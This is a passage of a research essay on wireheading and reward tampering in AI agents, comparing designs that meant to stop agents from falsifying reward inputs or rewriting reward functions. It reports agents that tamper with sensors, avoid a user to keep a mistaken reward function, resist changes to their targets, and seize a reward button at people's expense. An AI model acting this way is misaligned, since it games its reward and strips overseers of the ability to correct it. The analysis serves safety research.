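*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016), a companion paper by two of the same researchers, addresses the problem of falsified rewards. Its design is meant to keep the main convenience of reinforcement learning, which is that people can direct an agent by rewarding it instead of writing down what they want. The agent treats the reward as evidence about an unknown utility function and aims to maximise that function.

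The person who gives the rewards, called the principal, looks at the state of the world and sends the agent a number that reflects that state's true utility. The agent sees only the observed reward, which may differ from the number the principal sent if the agent has interfered with its sensors.

This is not enough to prevent wireheading. Suppose the cleaning machine tries a new way of arranging the furniture and estimates an 80 per cent chance that the principal values the result at 1 and a 20 per cent chance of 0, giving an expected utility of 0.8. If the machine also fixes its sensor to read 1, it will certainly observe a reward of 1. It will treat that reward as proof that the arrangement has a utility of 1, so it expects a utility of 1 from tampering. Everitt and Hutter prove that without a further restriction, this agent ranks its actions exactly as an ordinary reinforcement learner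 does.

The restriction they add compares two sets of beliefs. One, which they call B, covers the rewards that the agent expects to observe. The other, called C, covers the utility that it thinks the state really has. The agent may take an action only if the two agree for every state that the action might lead to:

B(observing reward r in state s) = C(state s having utility r)

If the machine leaves its sensor alone, it believes there is an 80 per cent chance that it will observe a 1 and the same chance that the state is worth 1. The two beliefs match, so the action is allowed. If it rigs the sensor, it is certain to observe a 1 but still thinks there is only an 80 per cent chance that the state is worth 1. The beliefs now differ, so the machine may not rig the sensor.

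The restriction rests on a general rule about evidence. Deciding to look in the fridge should not make anyone more confident that there is milk inside, although seeing the milk should. Everitt and Hutter compare self-delusion to looking in the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of one's eyes. An agent has rigged the evidence if it can predict, before seeing any, which way the evidence will push its beliefs.

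Once the restriction is in place, the observed reward drops out of the calculation:

value of an action = sum over states s and utility functions u of B(s, given the action) × C(u) × u(s)

The agent can still learn from the rewards it receives, but it cannot raise the value of an action by making those rewards higher than the state warrants.

This is a prohibition, like the last of the four constraints set out earlier, but the designers do not have to list the forbidden methods. Taping a photograph over the camera fails the test for the same reason as rewriting a memory cell.

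The two sets of beliefs must agree whenever the sensors are working properly, or the restriction will rule out actions that don't tamper with them. Everitt and Hutter leave open how to guarantee this agreement. They also assume that the sensors fail only when the agent deliberately interferes with them, and their model covers only a single action followed by a single reward. Some tampering would still pass the test. For example, the beliefs would match if the agent replaced its sensor with a device that showed 1 at random 80 per cent of the time. The agent would gain nothing by doing this, but if it happened anyway, the agent would learn its principal's wishes from noise.

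### Rocks and diamonds

In their later work, Everitt and colleagues divide reward tampering into two kinds. Function tampering means interfering with the reward function, including the feedback that people use to train or update it. The cleaning machine would do this if it rewrote the program that scores its camera images. Input tampering means interfering with the information about the world that the reward function receives. The machine could do this by taping a photograph over the lens.

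They illustrate function tampering with a small grid in which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward at each step is

(value of a diamond × diamonds in the goal area) + (value of a rock × rocks in the goal area)

The designers want diamonds, but the reward function initially gives +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds by mistake. The user corrects this when the agent passes the user's square. Two other squares on the grid hold the reward values, and the agent can flip a value between −1 and +1 by stepping on its square.

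| In the goal area | Reward with the mistake | Reward after correction | Reward with both values at +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| one rock | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| one diamond | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| one of each | 0 | 0 | 2 |

An ordinary reinforcement learner that plans well sets both values to +1 and collects everything. Its reward rises, but the user gets a goal area full of rocks.

The remedy is current-reward-function optimisation, which Everitt and colleagues trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that can rewrite their own code. The agent predicts the future states its plan would lead to and scores them all with the reward function it has now, rather than the one it would have by then. Changing a value in the reward function then gains the agent nothing directly, because it doesn't use the altered function to score the plan.

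The reward function may still change during the agent's life, so the agent might push rocks into the goal area for a while and later push them out again to make room for diamonds. The agent will behave very differently depending on whether it takes such reversals into account.

One variant does take changes to its function into account. It predicts that if it meets the user, its later self will collect diamonds, which its present function scores at −1 each. It therefore walks around the user, leaves the two value squares alone and gathers rocks, which preserves the mistake in its function. The 2016 paper calls this the realistic agent.

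The other variant plans as if it will keep pursuing its present reward function whatever happens. It therefore has no reason to avoid the user or to step on the value squares. It takes the direct route past the user, where its reward function is corrected, and then gathers diamonds as intended.

The second variant seems clearly better in this grid, but only because the one person who changes its reward function does so to correct it. It has no reason to protect its reward function, even from an accident or a vandal. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on whether it matters more to protect the function from accidents or to let the user change it. The 2016 paper describes other drawbacks of agents that protect their goals. An agent meant to learn its values gradually will have an incentive to turn itself into one that no longer learns. If its designers make it explore in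 a way that interferes with its present goal, it may remove the part of its program that does the exploring.

Everitt and colleagues also describe agents that try to avoid this choice by treating the user's corrections as information about a fixed target. Such an agent would visit the user as early as possible to find out whether it should be collecting rocks or diamonds. However, it might press the user for answers more forcefully than the user would like. It might also ignore a correction it judged uninformative, and that judgement would depend on its designers' assumptions about human behaviour.

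The guarantees for both variants also assume, among other things, that nobody else responds to the agent's reward function. If other agents can read that function, the agent may want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate, which is the first of Bostrom's exceptions.

Current-reward-function optimisation does not solve input tampering. If the present function scores camera images, it will give a high score to an imagined future in which a photograph of a clean floor covers the lens. Everitt and colleagues treat this as a separate problem that needs its own design principle. They credit Hibbard with an ingenious way of avoiding it, but note that he showed it to work only in specific cases.

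### What the argument leaves unsolved

Yampolskiy reviewed the claim that rational machines would choose not to wirehead, but concluded that wireheading remains an unsolved problem for self-improving systems above a certain level of capability. The technical results partly support his conclusion. They describe agents that would not change their own goals, but each result depends on something that nobody yet knows how to guarantee in a capable system, such as a correct match between a description and a learned model.

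These results also leave open whether other goals can hold a signal goal in check. Hibbard avoids wireheading by giving his agent a different final goal instead of a signal goal. This may be an excellent idea for a designer who has the choice, but we can learn little from it about an agent that already wants a high reading above everything else, except that the agent will try to keep that goal.

For an agent with several final goals, goal-content integrity preserves the whole combination, including the weights. The agent has a reason to keep health at its current weight, whether or not that weight is enough to make the override unattractive. If the weight is too low, the agent therefore has a reason to resist designers who try to increase it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly argues that staying in operation may serve one of an agent's goals without serving the whole set,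 so predicting whether the agent will resist shutdown requires knowing its goals and their weights.

The position therefore explains how an existing balance might last, but not how an agent comes to have a balance that restrains the signal.

### Whether rationality requires keeping a goal

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute even the claim that an existing balance would last. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, they argue that a rational agent need not preserve its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. Omohundro and Bostrom rely on means-rationality because they want their predictions to cover agents with almost any final goal.

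The objection is that an agent can give up a goal without breaking the rules of means-rationality. In a simplified version of one of the paper's examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight. She paints all day and does not press the button. On the second day, she no longer wants a blue wall, so she stops. She worked towards the goal for as long as she had it, so she did not break the rules on either day.

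Southan defended the paper in a discussion on the forum LessWrong, also titled *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*. One critic there replied that Marian makes her mistake when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall to be blue and knows it won't be unless she keeps her goal. On this view, keeping the goal is a necessary means to her end, just like buying the paint.

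The paper anticipates this reply. Marian has already dropped the goal when she fails to finish the wall, so she never fails at a goal she still has. The critic answers that means-irrationality consists in neglecting a necessary means rather than in failing, and Marian neglects one on the first day, while she still has the goal.

The critic seems right if having a goal involves wanting an outcome, because Marian can see on the first day that it will not happen. Southan and his co-authors have a better case if having a goal only commits an agent to acting on it while it lasts. Southan defines a goal as an end that an agent intends to bring about. Another commenter doubts that something is still a goal if the agent doesn't care whether it is achieved.

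One contributor distinguished two kinds of agent. The first adds up the value of future states as it judges them now, and so protects its goals. The second adds up their value as it will judge them at the time, which the contributor points out gives it an incentive to adopt goals that are very easy to achieve. These are the realistic and hedonistic methods, respectively, and another commenter suggested that the paper had in effect restated the theorem about hedonistic agents.

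Southan rejects the comparison. He says the paper claims only that dropping a goal would not be a failure of means-rationality, and does not predict that agents will change their goals. He adds that an agent need not gain any satisfaction from dropping a goal.

A commenter called Petr thought that the argument applied only to very short-sighted agents. Suppose two actions each produce ten paperclips, but one of them also changes the agent's goal from making paperclips to making cakes. An agent that counts only the next ten paperclips has no preference between the actions, but one that counts all the paperclips it will make in its lifetime avoids the action that changes its goal. According to a further comment, planning two steps ahead would usually be enough. Southan replied that short-sightedness is irrelevant because the argument concerns what rationality requires, not what any particular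 utility function would lead an agent to do.

Southan also agrees that keeping a goal usually helps an agent to achieve it, and is usually rational. He finds it plausible that real AI systems will have preferences that lead them to protect their goals. But he objects to deriving goal protection from rationality alone for every possible superintelligence, including ones very unlike people.

The second position still holds, but only conditionally. Everitt, Filan and colleagues had already concluded that goal preservation works only if an agent can anticipate the effects of changing itself and judges the future by its present utility function. Intelligence might enable an agent to meet the first condition, but their hedonistic agent shows that an intelligent agent need not meet the second. A designer who wants the cleaning machine to refuse the override therefore has to get right both its initial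 goals and how it judges its future.

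## The view that several goals can hold one another in check

The third position is that a signal goal can be stable and safe if it is only one goal among several. People seem to be a precedent, since most like pleasure but don't give up everything else for it. A common explanation is that the desire for health, safety and company competes with the desire for pleasure, though addiction shows that this competition can fail. An agent that protects its goals will also protect a bad balance between them as firmly as a good one, so a lot depends on how its designers combined them.

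In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) use biology to dispute a paper by David Silver and colleagues, which proposed that maximising a single numerical reward is enough to produce intelligence. Evolution selects for reproduction, they argue, but the animals it produces pursue food, water, sex and company, with no single goal behind them. Even salt intake is governed by several signals, including those from taste receptors and from detectors in the blood. One brain region may represent value on something like a common scale, but the relative values keep changing. Food, for example, is worth more to a hungry animal.

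Eating twice as much does not make up for having nothing to drink, so an agent that needs both food and drink cannot satisfy those needs by ignoring one and pushing the other to an extreme. Pihlakas (2025), in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, argues that AI systems should have goals with this structure.

This reasoning works only if satisfaction cannot outbid the other goals, which depends on the rule that combines them.

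### Weighted sums

The simplest rule multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds the results:

utility = w₁ × satisfaction + w₂ × health + …

Majha and colleagues' tile, which paid about 10¹⁶, has already shown one weakness of this rule. A large enough reading outweighs everything else. Small readings can do the same if they last. The blog post *Goal Hijacking* considers an agent that gets a single reward for finishing a task, plus an internal reward at every step, multiplied by a weight β. If the agent takes control of the internal reward and holds it at its maximum, R, for ever, the total is

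β × R / (1 − γ)

With β at 0.1, R at 1 and γ at 0.99, this comes to 10. A task reward of 10 that takes twenty steps to earn is worth about 8.2 at the start. If the agent would receive little internal reward while working on the task and none after finishing it, the agent abandons the task, even though a single step of internal reward is worth only a hundredth of the task reward.

The other weakness is that sometimes no choice of weights will make the cleaning machine compromise, even when every score is modest. Suppose the machine has three plans. One gives satisfaction 1 and health 0, another gives satisfaction 0 and health 1, and a compromise gives 0.45 on both. If the weights add up to 1, the compromise always scores 0.45, while at least one of the other plans scores 0.5 or more.

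*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) describes an alternative, Chebyshev scalarisation, which minimises the largest weighted shortfall of any goal from its ideal level. With an ideal of 1 for both goals and equal weights, the largest shortfall is 0.55 for the compromise and 1 for each extreme, so the rule selects the compromise. In the experiments of *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025), weighted sums struggled to find compromises of this kind. The Chebyshev rule did substantially better but still missed some.

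### Diminishing returns and set points

Another way to stop one goal from dominating is to make each further gain in it worth less. Pihlakas recommends this for goals with no natural limit, such as accumulating money. But the total value of those gains can still grow without limit. If utility is twice health plus the natural logarithm of satisfaction, a satisfaction reading of 10¹⁶ adds about 37, while health, scored from 0 to 1, adds at most 2.

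Taking the logarithm of health as well helps a little, because no reading can then compensate for a health score of exactly zero. But the machine would still choose the override over a life with satisfaction of 0.6 and health of 0.9, unless the override reduced health to less than about seven billionths. To keep the reading from dominating, the designers need to cap what it can contribute.

For bodily needs, Pihlakas proposes a set point, with a penalty for having too much as well as too little:

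utility = −[w₁ × (level₁ − target₁)² + w₂ × (level₂ − target₂)² + …]

Because the deficits are squared, equal weights make utility rise most when the most neglected need is addressed. Reducing a deficit of 6 by one unit improves utility by 11, while removing a deficit of 1 improves it by only 1. *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2021) uses loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains, to work towards a similar balance.

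If satisfaction has a set point of 60, a reading of 10¹⁶ would be a terrible result. But as with a cap, the machine will still prefer a reading of 60 produced by tampering with the measurement to an accurate reading of 50.

Squared penalties are also risky because they limit how good an outcome can score but not how bad. In *Research agenda for training aligned AIs*, Pihlakas warns that outsiders could manipulate such an agent by pushing one of its readings far out of range. A badly chosen target that the agent can never reach could have the same effect, because the agent may spend all its effort on that goal forever. He therefore thinks agents will sometimes have to abandon a goal.

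Pihlakas also expects agents with set points to accept correction more easily, because they would assume that their targets may change and would have no strong reason to prevent it. This does not follow from the set points alone. A machine with a target of 60 assigns a penalty of 400 to a future reading of 80, so it has a reason to resist having its target changed to 80, unless it plans like the agent that walked past the user in Everitt and colleagues' grid.

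### Accepting what is good enough

Vamplew and colleagues mention that some safety researchers favour satisficing, or accepting any plan that meets a set standard instead of looking for the best one. Like a cap, this rule gives the machine no reason to do the cleaning instead of overwriting its register.

A quantilizer is a more careful version. Its designers first supply a probability for every plan, reflecting how often a trusted operator would choose it. The agent ranks the plans by expected utility, keeps the best ones up to a fraction q of the total probability, and picks among those at random, in proportion to their original probabilities. It follows that

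chance of choosing a plan ≤ chance that the operator would choose it / q

If an operator would overwrite the register one time in a million and q is 1 per cent, the quantilizer does it at most one time in 10,000. The override probably has the highest score, so the agent will keep it among its possible plans, and the chance will be the full one in 10,000. Over 10,000 independent choices, the chance of at least one override is about 63 per cent. A quantilizer is therefore reasonably safe for a small number of decisions, but much less so for a machine that runs for years and needs only one success to take permanent control. The guarantee also depends on the designers knowing how a trusted operator would behave.

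A commenter on Pihlakas's post raises a different problem, using the example of an AI that wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin and finds effort mildly unpleasant. The AI won't build a fortress around the bin for a tiny increase in certainty about the count. But it might rent a server and run a copy of itself that doesn't mind effort, and the copy would keep working to make the count more certain. The commenter argues that having other goals wouldn't help, because the AI could pursue them while the copy builds the fortress.

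Pihlakas agrees that this could happen, and considers bounded goals necessary for safety but not sufficient. He denies that making the copy would have no downside for the original agent, since that agent would be answerable for what the copy did. He also thinks that a properly built copy would share all the original's goals. If it does, building the fortress will rate worse by the copy's own goals whenever it damages something the agent values. If the agent values nothing outside the bin and its lunch, the objection stands, because limiting how many paperclips are worth having does not limit how much certainty is worth having.

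### Thresholds and prices

Designers can also require a minimum level of health and let the machine maximise satisfaction within that limit. Reinforcement learning represents this as a constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process is a model in which the present state and action determine the chances of what happens next, and the constrained version adds a requirement:

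maximise satisfaction, subject to health ≥ h

A standard way of solving such problems is to combine the two goals using a multiplier, λ:

satisfaction + λ × (health − h)

The multiplier is the weight given to health. The learning algorithm raises this weight while health is below the threshold and lowers it, though never below zero, while health is above the threshold.

For example, suppose the machine spends a share x of its time on upkeep, which gives it a health score of x and a satisfaction reading of 1 − x². With no constraint, it does no upkeep. If the required health score h is 0.6, the weight on health settles at 1.2, and the machine spends 60 per cent of its time on upkeep, with a reading of 0.64. Raising h by 0.01 would then lower the reading by about 0.012.

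If the satisfaction reading grew by a factor of 10¹⁶, a fixed weight of 1.2 on health would become irrelevant, but a constraint's multiplier can rise to 1.2 × 10¹⁶, so the machine would still spend 60 per cent of its time on upkeep. This is the main advantage of a constraint over a weight, and designers would lose it if they capped the multiplier.

Extra health above the threshold has no value, so the machine will usually keep itself only just healthy enough. If the constraint covers only average health, the machine can meet a requirement of 0.6 by taking a gamble that leaves it in perfect condition 60 per cent of the time and wrecks it otherwise. Some methods therefore restrict the worst outcomes instead of the average.

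Some algorithms apply the threshold while choosing each action, which causes a problem in learning. Most reinforcement learning relies on the Bellman equation, which splits the value of a plan into the reward now and the value of what follows. This split works only if rewards add up. With a threshold they don't, because an hour of upkeep may be essential or worthless depending on how many hours the machine has already done.

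*A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) showed that, in one test with random outcomes, a threshold rule could lead an agent to choose a plan even though another had a better average outcome. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, report that some earlier methods could fail to reach the goal at all. An agent may therefore fail to learn a constraint that seems safe as written.

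### Strict priority

Under strict priority, also called lexicographic ordering, no amount of satisfaction can compensate for any loss of health. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) define it as a process in which the agent takes all possible plans, keeps those that do best on the first goal, then keeps those among them that do best on the second, and so on. Their example of a task that needs this is obeying Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, some of which matter categorically more than others.

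A weighted sum cannot give one goal strict priority over another, however large the weight. If health has a weight of 1,000 and satisfaction a weight of 1, a health gain of 0.0001 adds 0.1 to utility, so a satisfaction gain of 0.2 outweighs it. Vamplew and colleagues point out that no single number can represent this kind of ordering.

Unlike a threshold, strict priority doesn't require designers to know in advance what level of safety the agent can achieve. But it can make the agent use all its resources for tiny improvements. Suppose the machine has a 99.90 per cent chance of staying in working order if it spends a tenth of its time on upkeep, and a 99.91 per cent chance if it spends nine-tenths. Strict priority requires it to spend nine-tenths. Pihlakas imagines an AI that devotes the resources of the whole universe to checking that it is completely safe.

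Skalse and colleagues' algorithms include a tolerance, τ, which lets the agent treat nearly equal scores as ties. With a tolerance of 0.1 percentage points in this example, both levels of upkeep would pass, and satisfaction would decide between them. The tolerance applies at every step, though, so small concessions can add up. Skalse and colleagues prove that the eventual loss in the first goal is at most

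τ / (1 − γ)

which is a hundred times the tolerance if γ is 0.99. They also prove that their method of learning action values converges on the correct ordering, but only if the tolerance is smaller than every difference between the values of two actions, which designers cannot generally know beforehand. Nor do the algorithms guarantee safety while the agent is still learning.

Pihlakas suggests putting safety goals as a group before performance goals, while letting the agent trade safety goals against one another. This avoids a long ranking, but pursuing the safety goals could still use up all the agent's resources unless those goals have limits.

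### Reward for meeting a need

The methods so far take the scores as given. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, start a step earlier, with where an animal's rewards come from. They treat the state of the body as a point in a space with one dimension for each regulated quantity, such as temperature or glucose. The drive, D, measures how far that point is from the set point:

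D = (|target₁ − level₁|ⁿ + |target₂ − level₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

The constants m and n control the shape of the measure. The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

reward = D before − D after

This makes needs compete without any fixed weights. If m and n are both 2, the drive is the straight-line distance. An animal that is 3 units short of water and needs nothing else gets a reward of 3 for drinking its fill. If it is also 4 units short of food, its drive is 5, and drinking reduces the drive only to 4, so the same water is worth 1. Eating its fill is worth 2, so the animal eats first, after which the water is worth 3 again. Keramati and Gutkin cite calcium deprivation, which reduces animals' appetite for phosphorus, as an example of such competition.

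The total reward also has a ceiling. If D₀ is the drive at the start and the animal ends at its set point, the total is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

= D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The drive is never negative, so the amount subtracted cannot be negative either, and the total can never exceed D₀, the animal's initial drive. For instance, if the drive falls from 10 to 6, then 3, then 0, the animal receives 4, 3 and 3, which add up to 10 without discounting and 9.13 with γ at 0.9. The animal cannot gain by starving itself to enjoy the next meal more, because the growing hunger counts as a punishment, and the relief comes later and so counts for less.

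Keramati and Gutkin's main result also follows from the equation. Since D₀ is fixed, the plan that maximises total discounted reward also minimises total discounted drive, so seeking reward is equivalent to staying healthy. This requires γ to be below 1, because without discounting, every route from the same start to the same end earns the same total reward, including routes that nearly kill the animal.

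Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, extends the proof to an agent that can tamper. The agent has three needs, each starting at 0.5, and its drive is the sum of their squares, which is 0.75. One action resets all three needs to zero. The needs grow back, but their growth counts against the agent, so it cannot earn more than 0.75 from relief in one episode. Metoyer then calculated the combined reward for completing two simulated tasks. On each of 200 sampled layouts per task, at least one successful route earned more than 0.75 in total. The best plan therefore completes the task, with one or two resets along the way, but a standard learning algorithm usually failed to find such a plan.

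In Everitt and colleagues' terms, the reset is input tampering, because it changes the needs that the reward function takes as input. Function tampering would remove the ceiling, because an agent that rewrote the formula, or wrote a number directly into the register that stores its reward, could get as much reward as the register can hold.

Keramati and Gutkin consider a milder fault, in which very tasty food gives a bonus, T, on top of any relief. Suppose the drive is the square of the distance from the set point, and each portion adds K units to the body's stores. The animal then behaves as though its set point had risen by T / (2K), which is 2 units for a bonus of 8 and portions of 2 units. It overeats but eventually stops, because the penalty for excess grows until it cancels the bonus. A false reward can therefore shift a balance without destroying it, as long as the body's actual state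 still affects the total reward.

The theory covers only rewards that correspond to a regulated need, and Keramati and Gutkin leave open how to extend it to companionship or novelty. They also suggest that a set point that rises with experience might explain drug tolerance. If a machine's satisfaction target rose in the same way, the machine would lose the protection of a fixed limit.

### One utility function in three situations

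The override can raise or lower the same weighted sum, depending on what the scores measure. Suppose utility is P + 2H, where P is satisfaction and H is health. A balanced life with P = 0.6 and H = 0.9 has a utility of 0.6 + 1.8 = 2.4.

| Situation | Utility of the override | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| P can reach 10¹⁶; H is real health, from 0 to 1 | about 10¹⁶, whatever happens to H | override |
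| P and H are each at most 1; H is real health, which the override destroys | 1 + 2 × 0 = 1 | balanced life |
| P and H are each at most 1; both are readings that the agent can set | 1 + 2 × 1 = 3 | override |

In the second situation, the goals hold each other in check, as the third position predicts. But this depends on the override harming the machine's health. If the machine overwrites its register and keeps servicing its body, it has P = 1 and H = 0.9, which gives 2.8, more than the balanced life. The override raises P by 0.4, so the machine refuses it only if it also lowers H by more than 0.2.

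The health goal also gives the machine no reason to clean the floors, since it satisfies both its goals by being in perfect repair with its register at the maximum. Designers who want a clean building need to include that as a goal too, along with anything else they would be sorry to lose. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) proves more generally that, under certain conditions, a robot that optimises only some of the things people value will eventually make them worse off without limit, whichever of those things its designers chose to include.

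### When the constraint is also a reading

The third situation raises the central objection to this approach. An agent knows its health and security only through measurements, and it can falsify those as well. A better rule for combining the goals does not solve this, because a threshold of 0.6, a strict priority for health and a set point are all easy to satisfy if the agent can set the health gauge. Its actual health would then matter to the agent only as a means of keeping the readings high.

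Animals face a version of the same problem. Keramati and Gutkin propose that animals use taste and smell to estimate how food and drink will affect them, and that this estimate produces the reward. This would explain why animals seek saccharine, which has no calories, and why, in one experiment, thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water by mouth but not for water delivered straight to the stomach. The proof that seeking reward keeps an animal healthy holds only if these estimates are right on average.

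In the same line of experiments, when animals received some water by each route, the total amount, including the water they had not tasted, determined when they stopped. A separate measure of the body's state seems to act as a safeguard by ending the drinking, so a false signal from the tongue is not enough to keep the animal at the key.

One reply is to define health as a state of the world, which the machine estimates using its model, as in Hibbard's design. Only the constraint needs to be defined this way. The machine can still aim for a high satisfaction reading, provided that the reading has a ceiling. It will then predict that falsifying both gauges would leave its real body ruined, and it will score that plan at 1 instead of 3. This assumes that the machine's description of health refers to the body in its model, not the gauge.

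Another reply is to put the health gauge out of the agent's reach, like Eurisko's protected layer of code. The barrier would have to hold as the agent becomes more capable, and Yampolskiy doubts that it would. It would also have to protect both the gauge and what it measures, since a sealed thermometer can still be placed next to a heater. Several separate gauges would help, just as the body has several checks on salt. If the machine takes the lowest of three health readings, falsifying two of them gains it nothing. But the benefit disappears if all three readings pass through the same piece of memory.

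Designers could instead penalise tampering. In the third situation, the machine gains 0.6 more from falsifying both readings than from a balanced life, so a penalty above 0.6 would deter it. If the designers caught only one attempt in ten, the penalty would have to be above 6. Penalties of this size are manageable because the readings have a ceiling. If a reading could reach 10¹⁶, the penalty would have to be of the same order.

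Metoyer calculated how small the necessary penalty can be when relief is limited. In a simplified grid, the best plan no longer included the reset once the penalty for each use exceeded 0.0114 or 0.035, depending on how quickly the needs grew. The program that ran the task imposed this penalty, and the agent could not avoid it. A more capable agent might be able to. If the penalty is only a negative number in the reward signal, an agent that controls the signal can delete it. Lost time, energy or opportunities are harder to erase, but they will deter the agent only if it cares about them or needs them to keep the readings high.

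## The view that training on reward need not create a desire for reward

The first three positions start from an agent that already has its goals. Ring and Orseau, for instance, wrote reward into their agent's utility function and then worked out what it would do. Supporters of the fourth position ask how a trained agent would come to want a high reading. They think that training on reward usually produces other aims. If they are right, the problem of how to restrain a goal of maximising a signal doesn't apply to most trained agents.

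### What a reward does during training

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, strictly defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. The cleaning machine would meet this definition if it preferred a full register in a dirty building to an empty register in a clean one.

Turner's main example is a person who goes out for pizza with friends. The taste triggers a reward in the brain, and a process called credit assignment identifies the thoughts and decisions that led to it and makes them more likely in similar situations. Those thoughts were about seeing friends, how near the shop was and when to take out a wallet. None of them was about reward, so the person does not become more inclined to pursue it. If the person had gone in thinking about how rewarding the pizza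 would be, that thought would have been strengthened, and Turner accepts that this is one path to wireheading.

The essay concerns policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of an agent's actions directly, without using a model of the world. In a simple version, the agent stores a preference for each action, and an action's probability is proportional to e raised to that preference. After each action:

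change in preference for the action taken = learning rate × reward × (1 − its probability)

change in preference for any other action = −learning rate × reward × that action's probability

Suppose the cleaning machine has a 99.9 per cent chance of cleaning and a 0.1 per cent chance of overwriting its register. Cleaning earns a reward of 1, overwriting would earn 100, and the learning rate is 0.1. Each time the machine cleans, its preference for cleaning rises by 0.0001 and its preference for overwriting falls by the same amount. The reward of 100 does not affect these changes, because the machine has never received it.

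If the machine overwrites the register just once, its preference for doing so rises by about 10 and its preference for cleaning falls by about 10. The probability of overwriting then rises from 0.1 per cent to over 99.99 per cent. Many practical algorithms limit the size of a single update, which would slow the change but not alter its direction. Even at 0.1 per cent per step, the machine would probably try the override within 1,000 steps. Turner proposes keeping the button away from an agent until it can foresee what pressing it would do.

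He has since qualified the essay twice. In November 2022, he withdrew the general claim that reward strengthens whatever computations came before it, and wrote instead that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. In September 2023, he added that the essay was about policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the world.

### An agent that understands the button

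Turner then imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot eventually works out that the button changes how it thinks. If it wants the rubbish put away, it has a reason not to press the button, because doing so might change what it wants. This is Hibbard's argument about methamphetamine, applied to goals an agent acquired in training.

Those aims need not concern the task itself. If the cleaning machine earned most of its rewards on days when it kept its battery charged and stayed away from the stairs, it might come to value an intact body for its own sake. It might also come to care about the people whose approval usually came before a reward. Health and security could then be final goals, even though no designer wrote them into a formula.

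Such a machine might still take control of its register. Turner quotes Quintin Pope's remark that an AI would probably want control of the button to prevent changes to its values that it did not endorse. The machine would then guard the register to stop anyone from using it, and an outside observer might not be able to tell the machine from a signal-maximising agent.

### Whether training selects for reward-seekers

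Some theorems show that a reinforcement learner will eventually find the plan with the highest reward. Turner points out that if they applied to people, everyone would end up travelling to the other side of the world to take a sufficiently rewarding drug. The theorems assume that the learner explores its options thoroughly, but a real agent that tried every action would soon take one that killed it.

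A more common objection is that training keeps the agents that score well, so it must favour agents that want to score well. Turner replies that evolution selected for passing on genes but did not produce animals that care about passing on genes. He adds that selecting for reward selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies it. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours reaching red objects as much as it favours seeking reward.

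This reply shows that the objection proves too little, but not that reward-seeking is unlikely. The reply also depends on the goal and the reward never diverging during training.

Turner does not dispute that AIXI, the ideal agent on which Ring and Orseau based their own agents, would take control of its reward, but he doubts that real trained systems approximate AIXI. He also expects intelligent agents to acquire some desire for reward, but a secondary and weaker one. Human preferences may count against his view, because he thinks most people would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. But he is unsure how pleasure relates to the brain's reward signal, so this may not be a preference for reward in his sense.

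### Why an agent might refuse the first dose

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, reaches a similar conclusion about agents that plan. His *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* describes an agent with a model of the world and a learned estimate of how desirable each thing in it is. The agent cannot apply its reward function to an imagined future, so it finds out what reward an experience brings only by having that experience.

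Byrnes pictures this as an agent with a simple-minded demon in its head. Whenever the reward differs from what the agent expected, the demon edits the agent's desires, usually by changing the desirability of whatever the agent is thinking about at that moment:

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward received − reward predicted)

The agent plans with the values it has now, and the demon changes those values only afterwards. Suppose a drug would give the cleaning machine a reward of 10, but the machine values a dose at −3 because it expects damage to its body. It values cleaning at 6, and the learning rate is 0.5.

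| Doses so far | Value of another dose | Value of cleaning | Preferred plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 6 | cleaning |
| 1 | 3.5 | 6 | cleaning |
| 2 | 6.75 | 6 | another dose |

The machine can know from the start that a dose would give it a reward of 10. That knowledge is part of its model of the world, and it affects the machine's choice only if the machine already values reward. A machine that can foresee the last row of the table has a further reason to refuse the dose, which is to preserve its current goals (goal-content integrity).

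The same machine will seek the drug once it has had enough doses. In *Reward button alignment* (2025), Byrnes describes how developers could deliberately make an agent want people to press a reward button. They would need to give it a few actual rewards, since people become addicted to drugs by trying them. The agent should see each press just before the reward arrives, and any other sources of reward should be much weaker or switched off. It would not need millions of repetitions, just as a person doesn't need many delicious meals at a restaurant before planning to return.

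Byrnes thinks this is a terrible plan, because once the agent was capable enough, it would try to seize the button and would probably want to wipe out most or all of the people who could interfere. His account therefore predicts much the same danger as the first position, but only after the agent has received its first rewards. He is unsure whether the agent would insist on humans pressing the button or be content to build a robot to do it.

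A commenter on the essay objects that people addicted to drugs often want to stop wanting them, so the agent might treat its craving as foreign and work to remove it. Byrnes answers that people have this wish because many other drives compete with the drug, and in his plan the developers would have removed those drives first. On his view, then, health and security can restrain a desire for the button if other sources of reward keep them valuable to the agent.

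### Why the desire for reward might stay weak

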